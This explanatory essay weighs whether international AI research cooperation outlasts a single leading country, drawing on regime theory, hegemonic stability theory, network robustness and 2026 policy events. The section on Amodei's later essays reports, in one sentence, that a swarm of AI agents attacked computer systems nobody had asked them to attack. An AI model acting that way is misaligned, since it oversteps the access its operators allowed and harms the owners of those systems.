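# Whether international scientific collaboration on AI is more durable than single-country leadership

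## What is being compared, and what "durable" means

Scientists in different countries write papers together, attend the same conferences, share laboratories and sit on joint advisory bodies. Often, one country's researchers and firms also produce more of a field's important results than any other country's. Both are true of artificial intelligence (AI), and the question is whether the cooperation lasts longer than the lead.

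The question is what would remain if the United States lost its lead in AI, or kept the lead but left the joint bodies. So far, there is recent evidence only about leaving international bodies. In January 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop taking part in and funding 66 international organisations, 31 of them United Nations entities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The list includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, as Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* notes.

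A month later the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of a similar panel for AI, which is to publish a yearly assessment of existing research. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. AP (2026) reported that the American delegate told the Assembly her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Two American academics still joined the panel, which published a preliminary report in July.

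So a joint body can start work over the leader's objection, but this one reviews other people's research. According to its own report, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). If the United States stayed away for good, the other members would still have an assessment, but not the American supercomputers.

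### Four kinds of collaboration

International collaboration means research, or research governance, that people or states carry out jointly across borders. Arguments about how long it lasts tend to conflate four different things.

Co-authorship, together with the movement of people between countries, is the loosest form of collaboration. Two researchers can write a paper together without a treaty. Researchers in the United States and China wrote 13,631 AI papers together between 2003 and 2022, more than any other pair of countries, according to the National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023). Such ties need visas, grants and tolerant employers, but they begin and end separately, and nobody has to renew them as a whole.

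Conferences and journals connect people who may never work together. NeurIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference, takes submissions from many countries and puts them through the same review. For these connections to last, the organiser or publisher must survive and authors must remain willing to submit.

Shared laboratories are a much more substantial form of collaboration. AI has none on the scale of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, where member states jointly pay for accelerators that few of them would build alone.

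Governments also cooperate directly, through organisations, summits and networks of agencies. An intergovernmental organisation (IGO), such as the United Nations, has at least three member states, a permanent secretariat or headquarters, and regular meetings. The February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi was not an IGO, and neither is the network of AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. All of these arrangements depend on the consent of governments, which can withdraw it by memorandum.

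A political rupture affects these four at different speeds. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, observes that governments act on money and people, through funding conditions and visas, while co-authored papers are affected indirectly and after a publication lag. A state can quit an organisation in a day, but its scientists will go on publishing joint work they had already finished. Papers that keep appearing in the first year or so after a break are therefore weak evidence that the collaboration has survived.

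### How a paper comes to count as international

Much of the evidence on research ties comes from counting papers, so the counting rules matter. *Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field*, from NCSES, the US government's statistical centre for science and engineering, classes an article as international if at least two authors list institutions in different countries, whatever their nationalities. If a Chinese researcher in Boston writes a paper with an American colleague there, it counts as domestic. If she moves to Shanghai, their next paper together counts as international, though the partnership is the same. The technical appendix to the National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025) warns that authors may also hold honorary posts or have moved since doing the work.

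The way papers are credited to countries also complicates the comparison. If a paper has one author in the United States, two in France and one in Canada, whole counting gives each country one paper, while fractional counting gives the United States a quarter, France a half and Canada a quarter. The Board uses fractional counts to measure national output and whole counts to measure collaboration, and it cautions that the figures are not directly comparable.

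International collaboration can be measured by the number of papers with foreign co-authors or by their share of all papers, and the two can move in opposite directions. Wagner reports that China's publications rose from about 604,000 in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, and its purely domestic ones from about 464,000 to 1.08 million. By subtraction, papers with foreign co-authors rose from roughly 140,000 to 230,000, while their share of the total fell from about 23 to 18 percent. Wagner attributes the falling share mostly to faster growth in domestic output. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a similar fall in machine learning, between 2020 and 2024, to a reduction in work between China and the United States. A falling share alone cannot show which explanation is correct, and both can be right here, since the first concerns all of China's science and the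 second a single field and a single pair of countries.

A different approach compares the number of joint papers with what the size of the two countries would lead one to expect. The National Science Board's index of collaboration between countries *x* and *y* is

IC = (C_xy / C_x) / (C_y / C_w)

where C_xy is the number of papers they wrote together, C_x and C_y are each country's total of international papers in the field, and C_w is the world total. A value of 1 means that *y* appears among *x*'s partners about as often as it appears in international work generally. Slovakia and Czechia score above 30 in AI.

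*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) measures collaboration between countries relative to random networks that preserve, on average, each country's number of partners and volume of joint work. It counts a link as significant if the real figure is more than two standard deviations above the random ones. The link between the United States and China, the most productive partnership in AI research, fails that test for 2017 to 2021. It had also been falling further below the expected level since 2000, although the raw number of joint papers rose. The raw number probably deserves more weight in judging durability, because it tracks how much joint work gets done. The relative measure is better at showing whether two countries are drifting apart before their joint work declines.

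### Three kinds of leadership

"Leadership" is also ambiguous. It can mean producing the largest share of important papers, having the best systems, or having the power to set rules and fund others, and in AI no one country leads in all three.

The number of papers a country publishes is a poor guide to its standing in AI. Boothby and Schneider's *International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields* reports that China produced 35 percent of the world's AI articles in 2022, India 18 percent and the United States 10 percent, yet hardly anyone would rank India ahead of the United States in AI. Citations are a somewhat better guide. NCSES finds that 1.8 percent of American papers in computer and information sciences in 2022 were among the most cited 1 percent in their field, against 1.4 percent of Chinese papers. But these figures are success rates, not shares of the world's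 top papers. Across all sciences, China published about twice as many papers as the United States that year, with a rate of 1.3 percent against 1.7, so it very likely had more top papers in total. The difference between rate and share matters for historical comparisons because the historian Mitsutomo Yuasa defined a centre of science by share, as a country with over 25 percent of the world's notable results in a period.

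Patents show a similar split. Inventors in China received three-quarters of AI international priority patents in 2024, while American AI patents have the highest citation share, according to NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026).

By leading in AI, most people now mean having the best frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The UN panel found that companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, and the United States has a large advantage in computing power. Papers are a poor measure of this kind of lead because a company can build a system and publish very little about it.

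On rules, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on ‘Domination’*, recall that the first Trump administration worked with allies to establish the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. More than 50 countries have endorsed them. On funding, *NSB Report on U.S. Science and Engineering Released Amid Dismissals* (Cobb, 2026) reports that China passed the United States in total research and development spending for the first time in 2024. A country can evidently lose one kind of lead years before it loses another, so anyone making a claim about how long leadership lasts has to specify the kind.

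### A leader may pay for the cooperation

A country can also lead through international cooperation. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of a Reuters report, describes a draft State Department letter that threatens to exclude countries that also join China's rival World AI Cooperation Organization.

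International collaboration and single-country leadership also overlap in ordinary research. According to NCSES, researchers in the United States took part in 32 percent of all internationally co-authored articles in 2023. A good part of the work counted as collaboration therefore involves the leading countries, and treating the two as separate competitors would count some of the same activity twice. It is more useful to ask what happens to joint work when it loses the leading country's funding or consent.

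### Three senses of durability

Durability is how long an arrangement keeps doing its work and whether it recovers after a shock. An arrangement that exists only formally is not durable. Durability can be measured by lifespan, from founding to closure; continued activity, such as meetings, experiments or publications; and recovery, meaning whether activity resumes after a war, a budget cut or a member's departure, and how long that takes.

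These measures can rank the same two arrangements differently, as they do for the UN panel and the US government's AI testing centre, a small division of the Commerce Department. The centre dates from the Biden administration and is older than the panel, so it is ahead on lifespan. But the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that administration officials told the centre in June 2026 to stop issuing public reports, though it went on testing models internally. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes it as still not publishing in November and without a permanent head. The panel published its first report in the meantime, so it is ahead on public activity.

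Recovery is harder to judge. The centre has survived a change of president, two changes of name and the loss of two directors within a year, but it has not regained its public work. The panel has survived one hostile vote but has not yet faced a serious funding cut. Its members' terms run to February 2029. Nine months is too short a period to show which of the two is more durable, but the comparison does show that the answer depends on how durability is measured.

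### Measuring the life of something still alive

Researchers who study how long organisations or leads last usually work with the hazard, which is the chance that something that still exists will end in the next year. Suppose there have only ever been five joint laboratories. Three closed, at ages 5, 10 and 15, and two are still running, at ages 30 and 40.

The two running laboratories have an average age of 35, but concluding from them alone that joint laboratories are sturdy would be survivorship bias, the error of judging how long things last from only those that lasted. The error is easy to make because CERN is famous, while few people could name a joint laboratory that closed after six years. The average for the closed laboratories alone is 10, which is too low. The average for all five is 20, which is also too low because two are still running. Their lifespans are right-censored, meaning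 that the record stops before they end, so we know only that they will last at least 30 and 40 years.

The hazard calculation includes laboratories that are still open without assuming when they will close. The five laboratories existed for a combined 100 years, during which three closed, so the hazard is about 3 percent a year. If it stays constant, the chance of lasting *t* years is 0.97 to the power *t*, or about 74 percent for ten years and 22 percent for fifty, and the average lifespan is about 33 years.

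The hazard may not stay constant as an organisation ages. If it falls, a long history is a reason to expect the organisation to last. If it is flat, a body founded in 1954 is as likely to close next year as one founded in 2024. If it rises, as it might for a laboratory whose main machine is wearing out, an older organisation is more likely to close soon than a younger one.

The choice of starting date also affects how durable collaboration appears. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents in September 2026, and VOA reported in November that it was not yet in operation. If it never opens, a list of working channels will omit it and make such channels look more durable than they are.

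Leadership also has a hazard, the chance that the leading country loses its place in the next year. Most historical leads have ended, so their full length is known, while many international organisations are still running. Comparing the length of past leads with the current ages of existing organisations therefore mixes complete records with censored ones, and it leaves out the organisations that have already ended.

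There are three views on which arrangement lasts longer. One is that cooperation outlasts any leading country, because researchers seek out the best partners and rebuild their ties without waiting for a government. Another is that cooperation depends on a leading country's money and protection, and decays when the leader weakens or loses interest. The third is that a pluralist research ecosystem outlasts both a single leader and a single joint institution. In such an ecosystem, many centres with separate funding and methods read each other's work but answer to no common authority.

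## The case that cooperation outlasts any leading country

AI poses a problem much like one the political scientist Robert Keohane studied in the early 1980s. After the Second World War, the United States was the driving force behind the main institutions of the world economy, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a set of trade rules. By the 1970s its lead in resources had shrunk, and it had become less willing to fit its interests to those of Europe and Japan. Hegemonic stability theory, which holds that cooperation needs a dominant state, implied that the institutions would decay too. Keohane (1984) argued in *After Hegemony* that they could survive.

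### Why governments keep what a leader built

Keohane uses "regimes" to mean the principles, rules and procedures that governments come to expect of each other in some area, often with an organisation attached. He distinguishes cooperation, in which governments adjust policies that clash, usually after bargaining, from harmony, in which each state's policies happen to suit the others and no institution is needed. Quarrels among members are therefore normal and don't show that a regime is failing.

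Keohane next explains why useful bargains often fail, using an example in the style of the economist Ronald Coase. A paint factory's soot dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. The laundry could protect itself for $20,000, and the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry could offer it $15,000 to stop, and both would gain. But this works only if legal rights are clear, both sides have full information and bargaining costs nothing. Governments meet none of these conditions. Each worries that the other knows more than it admits or will break its word later, much as a buyer worries about a used car, so some bargains that would help both sides never happen.

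Regimes reduce these obstacles. They set general rules, so governments needn't renegotiate them for every dispute. They give officials a place to meet and discuss several issues together, so a government can trade a concession on one for a gain on another. Most important for Keohane, they provide information, including a standard for judging whether other governments keep their promises. A state that breaks one rule may then find it harder to reach its next agreement, even on a different issue.

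The same obstacles make a regime hard to start and hard to replace, which helps an existing one last. Founding one may take a severe crisis or a hegemon, a state with far more resources than the rest. Once the regime is running, it produces information that makes further agreements easier to reach. Officials get to know their counterparts, and governments organise their departments to match the way the regime groups issues. An unhappy member has to compare the regime with whatever could realistically replace it, which may be nothing. Members can't recover the effort they spent founding the regime, and they would all have to repeat it to build a substitute.

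Keohane supports this with a model that Oliver Williamson built for markets with only a few large firms. The model has two stable states, one with a lot of communication and cooperation and one with little of either. Firms need much better conditions to move from the low state to the high one than to stay in the high one. If governments behave similarly, conditions can get a good deal worse, for instance because the leading country declines, before cooperation collapses. Keohane concludes that regimes "tend to evolve rather than to die".

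Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* that cooperation could persist without hegemony, citing as evidence that the IMF and GATT had outlived the period of American dominance. Protectionism grew in the 1970s, but the volume of industrial countries' exports fell only in the severe recessions of 1975 and 1982–83. Three decades later, in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) described this claim as a major theme of the book.

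The argument has limits, several of which come from Keohane's book. He predicted a long lag between the decline of American power and the disruption of the regimes, not that the regimes would last forever. He was also mostly concerned with a leader that loses influence but keeps participating. A leader that withdraws, as the United States has from dozens of organisations, stops contributing money and information. The argument also applies best to established institutions, and the UN's new AI panel has had little time to become useful enough that members would miss it.

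Research is a particularly hard case. Keohane notes that weak states have more reason than strong ones to join schemes for sharing research and development, since they have much to gain and little to give, but less reason to fund research of their own. "Without the strong states, the enterprise as a whole will fail," he writes. He cites a study of the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up in the 1970s. Commercial interests and national rivalries appear to have blocked extensive cooperation in its energy research programme. Anyone who uses *After Hegemony* to argue that a joint AI laboratory could do without the United States has to address this passage.

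### Science without a director

Most research ties involve no treaty, and a different argument applies to them. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gave its classic statement in *The Republic of Science*. He asks the reader to imagine a group of helpers with a very large jigsaw puzzle. If each works alone on a share of the pieces, they make almost no progress, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. If they work in sight of one another, each can respond whenever someone else places a piece. A single person directing them would limit the group to what that person could do alone.

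Polanyi argues that scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading each other's published results and choosing their next problem accordingly. They also need common standards, which he says can exist without a central authority. No scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but scientists in adjoining specialities can judge each other's work, and chains of this overlapping competence connect astronomy to medicine. If this is right, losing any one country would not stop the work.

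Polanyi was mainly arguing against central planning, though, and he did not think science was indestructible. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote, citing Soviet genetics as a branch that the state shut down for 25 years. He also explicitly set aside research in industrial and government laboratories, where most work on frontier AI is done. His jigsaw method depends on helpers seeing each piece as it goes in, and other researchers cannot see a company's work when it keeps its training methods secret.

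Wagner and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Network Structure, Self-Organization and the Growth of International Collaboration in Science*, looked for self-organisation of this kind in data. Between 1990 and 2000, the number of internationally co-authored papers in a large citation index rose from 51,596 to 121,432, or from 8.7 to 15.6 percent of the total. They found each of the usual explanations insufficient. Sharing the cost of big machines could not account for the growth, because collaboration grew in every field. The internet helped people to continue a project, but nearly all collaborations began face to face. Specialisation did not fit either, because geophysics as a whole was more international than seismology, its more specialised subfield.

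One explanation for how scientists choose collaborators is preferential attachment, in which newcomers to a network tend to link to whoever already has many links. Researchers look for partners with skill, resources and reputation, and a well-connected colleague offers more of all three. Established scientists receive many such approaches and choose the partners who will add most to their own work. These collaborations bring citations and further funding, which attract more partners. Governments can affect the incentives, but they rarely decide who works with whom outside large facilities and coordinated programmes.

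To test the idea, Wagner and Leydesdorff took 19,147 articles from six sub-fields in 2000 and counted each author's links among the international papers. Preferential attachment tends to produce a power law,

P(k) ~ k^−γ

where P(k) is the share of authors with *k* links. If γ is 3, authors with 20 links are one-eighth as common as authors with 10, so a few people hold a great many of the ties. The estimates ran from about 2.3 in mathematical logic to 3.6 in virology. The curve fitted only the middle of the distribution, and the two researchers put the deviations at the ends down to institutions, which bring in newcomers and maintain an established elite.

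A power law in a single year is consistent with preferential attachment but doesn't prove it, and Wagner and Leydesdorff asked for further tests by simulation. A larger problem is that they explain growth in a decade when borders were opening, not what happens when a leading country drops out. The closest event they mention, the fading of the network around the Soviet Union and its allies during the 1990s, is evidence against the idea that cooperation outlasts a leading country. Yet Shulgin, Zinkina and Butova (2018), in *Historical Evolution of Global Scientific Collaboration*, found that Russia was still the main research partner of several post-Soviet countries in 2016, although its cluster had become visibly smaller by 2001.

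Later work gives the self-organising account some support. *International Collaboration in Science* (2013) reports that the leading group in the co-authorship network had grown to more than 40 countries, despite an earlier fear that about 14 would monopolise it. *Network Evolution and National Interests* (2026) restates the theory, describing a global network whose dynamics are largely independent of the national systems that "fund, train, and support its participants". That national support is also the main reason to doubt the account. *The Globalization of Science* (2024) points out that national governments pay for global science, and that there is no large international source of research money apart from some philanthropy. Scientists who choose their partners freely may therefore still lose the salary, visa or equipment that made the partnership possible.

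### Spare links and spare copies

The simplest reason to expect cooperation to outlast a leading country is that when several countries hold the same knowledge, the loss of one doesn't destroy it. Suppose each of three archives has a 10 percent chance of closing in the next decade. If the closures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If one government pays for all three, the closures are no longer independent, and the chance of losing them all may be close to one in ten.

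Geoscientist's *Connection matters* reports that American authorities recently ended data collection for an index of polar sea ice and took national climate assessments offline. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society, and partners in other countries responded with a project to make such data more resilient. Copies can preserve the old records, but new measurements still need funding.

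Links between countries can be redundant too. If five countries form a ring in which each works with its two neighbours, any one of them can leave and results can still pass between all the others, though the longest route grows from two steps to three. If four countries instead work only with a fifth, which acts as a hub, the rest can carry on as before when one of the four leaves, but no connections remain if the hub leaves.

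A random departure therefore does no serious harm to the hub arrangement four times out of five, and it always leaves the ring connected. The ring does worse when two countries leave. Of the ten possible pairs of leavers, five are neighbours, whose exit leaves the other three countries connected, and five are not, whose exit cuts one country off from the other two. So the ring splits half the time. The hub arrangement fails only when the hub is one of the two leavers, which is 40 percent of the time, but then none of the three remaining countries are linked to each other. Redundancy protects cooperation only to a limited extent in a ring because a ring has few spare links.

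### When the hub goes

Large hub-based networks behave like the small one, as Albert, Jeong and Barabási showed in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). They compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One had links spread fairly evenly, while the other grew by preferential attachment and so had hubs. Removing 5 percent of the nodes at random did not change the average distance between nodes in the hub network, because most nodes have few links and other nodes' routes don't depend on them. Removing the best-connected 5 percent instead doubled the distance. The hub network broke into fragments when about 18 percent of its nodes were removed this way, compared with about 28 percent for the even network. Crucitti, Latora and colleagues, in *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, used a different measure and also found that hub networks tolerate random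 errors well but are extremely vulnerable to attacks.

This complicates the self-organising account, because Wagner and Leydesdorff propose preferential attachment as its mechanism. Preferential attachment may explain how scientific ties grow without a government directing them, but it also concentrates those ties on a few people. The nodes in their data are individual authors, whose retirements and job changes are scattered across countries and do little damage to the whole network. But when a leading country closes its borders or cuts its grants, many of its hubs lose partners at once, which looks much more like the targeted removal.

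International collaboration also has a hub. Shulgin and colleagues linked each country to its most frequent co-authorship partner for each year from 1991 to 2016. The links formed a wheel with the United States at the centre, and its position became more dominant over time. Their method exaggerates the effect because it leaves out every partner except the largest.

The next analysis offers the best reply to the hub objection. It removed the links to the United States and connected each country to its next-largest partner. The network stayed connected, with the United Kingdom as the main connecting country, and regional clusters appeared around Germany, France, Spain and Brazil, with a sizeable Asian one around China and Japan. These partnerships already existed, so researchers who lost American colleagues would not have to start from nothing. The analysis cannot show how much work they would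 lose, because it relies on papers written while the United States was still taking part.

The simulations also leave out re-linking, so a node that loses its connections stays disconnected. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a longer review by Albert and Barabási, acknowledges that robustness almost always has a dynamic side but sets it aside to study fixed networks. In the five-country example, three new links would reconnect all four remaining countries after the hub leaves. Whether those links form depends on what they require. Co-authoring a paper takes a shared interest and some time, but replacing a large laboratory takes a budget.

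People have started to rebuild international scientific ties without the American government. AGU's *All in this Together* announces a portal, set up with an alliance of American universities, where researchers in the United States can nominate themselves as authors and reviewers for the UN climate panel. Zhao (2026), in *Filling the US gap at Science-Policy Bodies*, reports a call in the journal *Science* for American scientists and organisations to fill the gap left by their government. Such efforts can keep supplying an international body with expertise, but they don't replace a government's vote or contributions.

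### Who makes the argument about AI

*Who Fills the Void When the United States Turns Away* (2025), by the international higher education specialists Glass, de Wit and Altbach, applies this argument to American science in general, with AI as one example. It says the United States is giving up its advantage through "deliberate withdrawal" just when cooperation on climate, pandemics and AI matters most. For the three writers, the question is "not whether the world will adapt, but how quickly ...", which leaves room for a long and damaging gap. A computer security researcher gives a firsthand account of adapting in Undark's *The Uncertain Future of International Scientific Collaboration* (2026), reporting that immigration problems are leading scientists to avoid presenting at conferences in the United States and describing a search for venues elsewhere.

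The fullest version of this argument for AI governance comes from a 2026 article by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published the same month as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It proposes that AI safety institutes, including independent and university ones, act as "trusted nodes within an international network rather than isolated national projects". They would share methods for testing systems and a common format for reporting incidents. The article argues that political agreement will be slow but that "technical cooperation need not wait". This is close to Wagner and Leydesdorff's account, except that the network is made up of institutes rather than scientists.

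The article uses the internet as its model, calling it resilient because independent organisations follow common standards without a single authority. Albert and colleagues tested the internet of their day. Random failures of 2.5 percent of its nodes did no measurable harm, but losing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled the average distance between nodes, and at about 3 percent the network began to break apart. A network without a central authority can therefore still depend on a few members. The Atlantic Council article notes that institutions in a handful of countries develop and evaluate many of the most influential models. If one of those countries left, common reporting formats would let the remaining institutes keep comparing results but would not give them access to unreleased models from that country's companies.

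## The case that a leading country holds cooperation together

Economists and political scientists long ago studied the problem that AI safety institutes would face if they lost access to a departing leader's models. One country often owns, or pays for, what makes cooperation worthwhile. Hegemonic stability theory, which Keohane was answering, is an attempt to explain why the others might not manage without that country.

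### Who pays for what everyone uses

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in a 1973 history of the Great Depression that in a crisis, some country has to keep buying other countries' goods, go on lending abroad when private lenders stop, and supply cash during a panic. Britain had done this before the First World War, but by 1929 it no longer could, and the United States wasn't yet willing to. Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs exactly one country to act as stabiliser.

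The political scientists Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin extended the argument from crises to open trade in general, and gave the leader more selfish motives. They argued that open markets suit the country with the most competitive firms, and that this country can put pressure on reluctant partners. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* describes how others applied the theory to money. These scholars credited Britain with the persistence of the gold standard and the United States with the quarter-century of fixed exchange rates that ended in 1971, and blamed the instability between the wars on the lack of a leader.

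The argument rests on the problem of public goods, which people can use whether or not they have helped pay for them. Suppose ten countries could all use the readings from a network of ocean buoys that costs $30 million a year. The readings are worth $40 million a year to one large country and $5 million to each of nine small ones. The large country comes out $10 million ahead even if it pays the whole bill, so it pays. Each small country gets its $5 million either way, so it contributes nothing. None of the nine would build the network alone, since it would lose $25 million a year.

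Suppose the large country declines relative to the other nine, so that the readings are worth $22 million to it and $7 million to each of the others. Any country that paid the $30 million cost alone would now lose money: $8 million for the large country and $23 million for a small one. If each country decides for itself, the network closes, even though the readings are still worth $85 million to the ten countries together.

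Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, traces the general point to the economist Mancur Olson. An actor that is large relative to its group has more reason than a small one to provide a shared good and to organise others to provide it. This is the strongest part of the theory because it doesn't assume the leader is generous. It also explains why a leader may tolerate free riders for decades and then stop after a fairly modest decline.

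The historical support is thinner. The theory generalises from two cases, Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States in the mid-twentieth, and Keohane noted that scholars were already beginning to question whether Britain had been hegemonic in any meaningful sense. The theory's timing may have helped it spread. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, recalls that it took hold among American scholars when their country's dominance seemed to be slipping. *Hegemonic stability theory*, a guide from Middlebury College, points out that Krasner defines power inconsistently, sometimes treating it as a matter of degree and sometimes asking only whether a hegemon exists. If cooperation can also lag behind power by an unspecified number of years, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

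### A few countries can also pay

In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) identified two assumptions the argument depends on. The first is that the thing supplied is a public good. The second, which he thought likely to fail, is that states cannot act collectively, so each decides alone whether to contribute.

In the buoy example, after the large country's decline, it and two small countries together value the readings at $36 million, which is more than the $30 million cost. If the large country pays $18 million and its partners pay $6 million each, the large country gains $4 million and each partner gains $1 million. A partner that left could not free-ride, because the two remaining countries would value the readings at only $29 million and the network would close.

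Five small countries could continue without the large one. The readings are worth $35 million to the five together, so each could pay $6 million and still gain $1 million. If one left, the readings would be worth $28 million to the remaining four, less than the $30 million cost. If these numbers resembled a real research programme, a leader's departure would be expensive for the others but would not necessarily end it.

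Snidal went further and argued that a hegemon's decline can leave the group better off, with the benefits shared more fairly. In the example, the network stays the same size, so the only improvement is fairer sharing. But a group that splits the bill has reason to buy more buoys than a leader paying alone, which buys only as many as serve its own interests.

Forming the group is difficult. There are 126 ways to choose five payers from nine small countries, and a country that stays out gains $7 million instead of $1 million, so each has a reason to wait for the others to commit. *After Hegemony* relies on existing institutions to solve this kind of problem. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a study of the G7 (the group of seven large industrial democracies), similarly argues that a few powerful countries can jointly stabilise the world economy, but that power and global interests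 aren't enough without an arrangement that shapes how they behave together.

Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation need not vanish when a hegemon declines, but called his defence of that claim ill-founded and built a different model to support it.

Snidal's other assumption, about public goods, matters more for AI. A published method for testing AI systems is close to a public good because any institute can use it, but the owner of advanced chips or unreleased models can refuse to share them. A country that controls goods like these can exclude free riders, deciding who joins and what they must do in return. That makes the leader more important to the cooperation than it was to the buoys, and makes the cooperation more exclusive. Snidal distinguished a "benevolent" strand of the theory from a "coercive"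 one, and cooperation over chips fits the coercive one better.

### American money and European science

A leading country may also use research cooperation to extend its influence. In *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe*, the historian John Krige argues that influential Americans worked with European elites after the Second World War to promote American scientific, technological and Cold War aims. They worked through organisations including the Rockefeller and Ford foundations and NATO's Science Committee. The French national research centre, the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen and CERN received American money and attention, and Americans tried to bring European work in physics, molecular biology and operations research closer to their own.

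CERN shows how this could work. In 1950, at a conference of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a resolution encouraging countries to set up regional laboratories. European governments then founded CERN and paid for it. The United States did not become a member state.

In Krige's account, American leadership depended on more than money. European scientists and officials had their own aims, and Americans could not simply impose a blueprint on them. Cooperation served American leadership partly because Europeans wanted what it offered. This supports the claim that a leader helps to start joint institutions. It gives less support to the claim that those institutions need the leader afterwards, because European governments were paying for CERN and had their own reasons to keep it open.

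### A lead first, then allies

Two essays from 2024 made the AI version of the argument, in which democracies first get ahead and then cooperate on terms they set. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote one of them. He expected artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to bring military dominance. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him comparing this advantage to that of nuclear weapons.

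Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote the other, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure its chip supply, limit its adversaries' access to chips and achieve military superiority. It would then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Over time, staying outside would become the worse choice for other countries. The physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of the strategy, notes that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, call it the "entente". The strategy addresses the free-rider problem because the coalition can withhold these benefits from countries that don't support it.

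The Trump administration adopted part of this approach in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which promotes exports of American chips, models and software to countries willing to join an American-led alliance. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that to win the AI race, the United States must produce the best technology, secure its supply chains and "ensure American-led systems are the global default".

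Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives two reasons why an American lead would help cooperation. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments may hesitate to regulate. The company also argues that talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities. It wants policymakers to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

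The first reason is plausible even though its source, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors. The second is more doubtful. A country that is far behind may agree to talk because it has little choice, but it may also suspect that any agreement will keep it behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. *The Race to What* also asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long.

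Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent again gave priority to the US lead in AI on 20 November 2026, days after Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. He called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He had just returned from the talks between Trump and Xi, and he presented their agreement on military AI as something competition would not affect.

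### What Amodei changed

By then Amodei had revised part of his position. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 essay he wanted governments to be able to keep some dangerous systems off the market. But according to The Decoder, he still framed international cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies protected by supply chains and export controls.

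In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to improve AI more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that these steps need not happen strictly in that order, so cooperation with China no longer had to wait for the other steps.

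Anthropic's CEO kept the priority on an American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he opposed any slowdown that would let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and still supported chip restrictions. In a second part, published on 30 November, he proposed a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models to develop their successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also quotes him repeating that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

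In Amodei's argument, the lead now also gives democracies room to slow down, and its size limits how far they can do so alone. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) points out this constraint. Amodei hopes that slowing down could give safety work an extra year or two, while Anthropic estimated in May that American systems were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless the lead is much larger than several months, or export controls slow China as well, democracies would need China's cooperation to take the full year or two without losing their lead. On Amodei's premises, the leader may therefore need its rival's cooperation sooner than the 2024 strategy implied.

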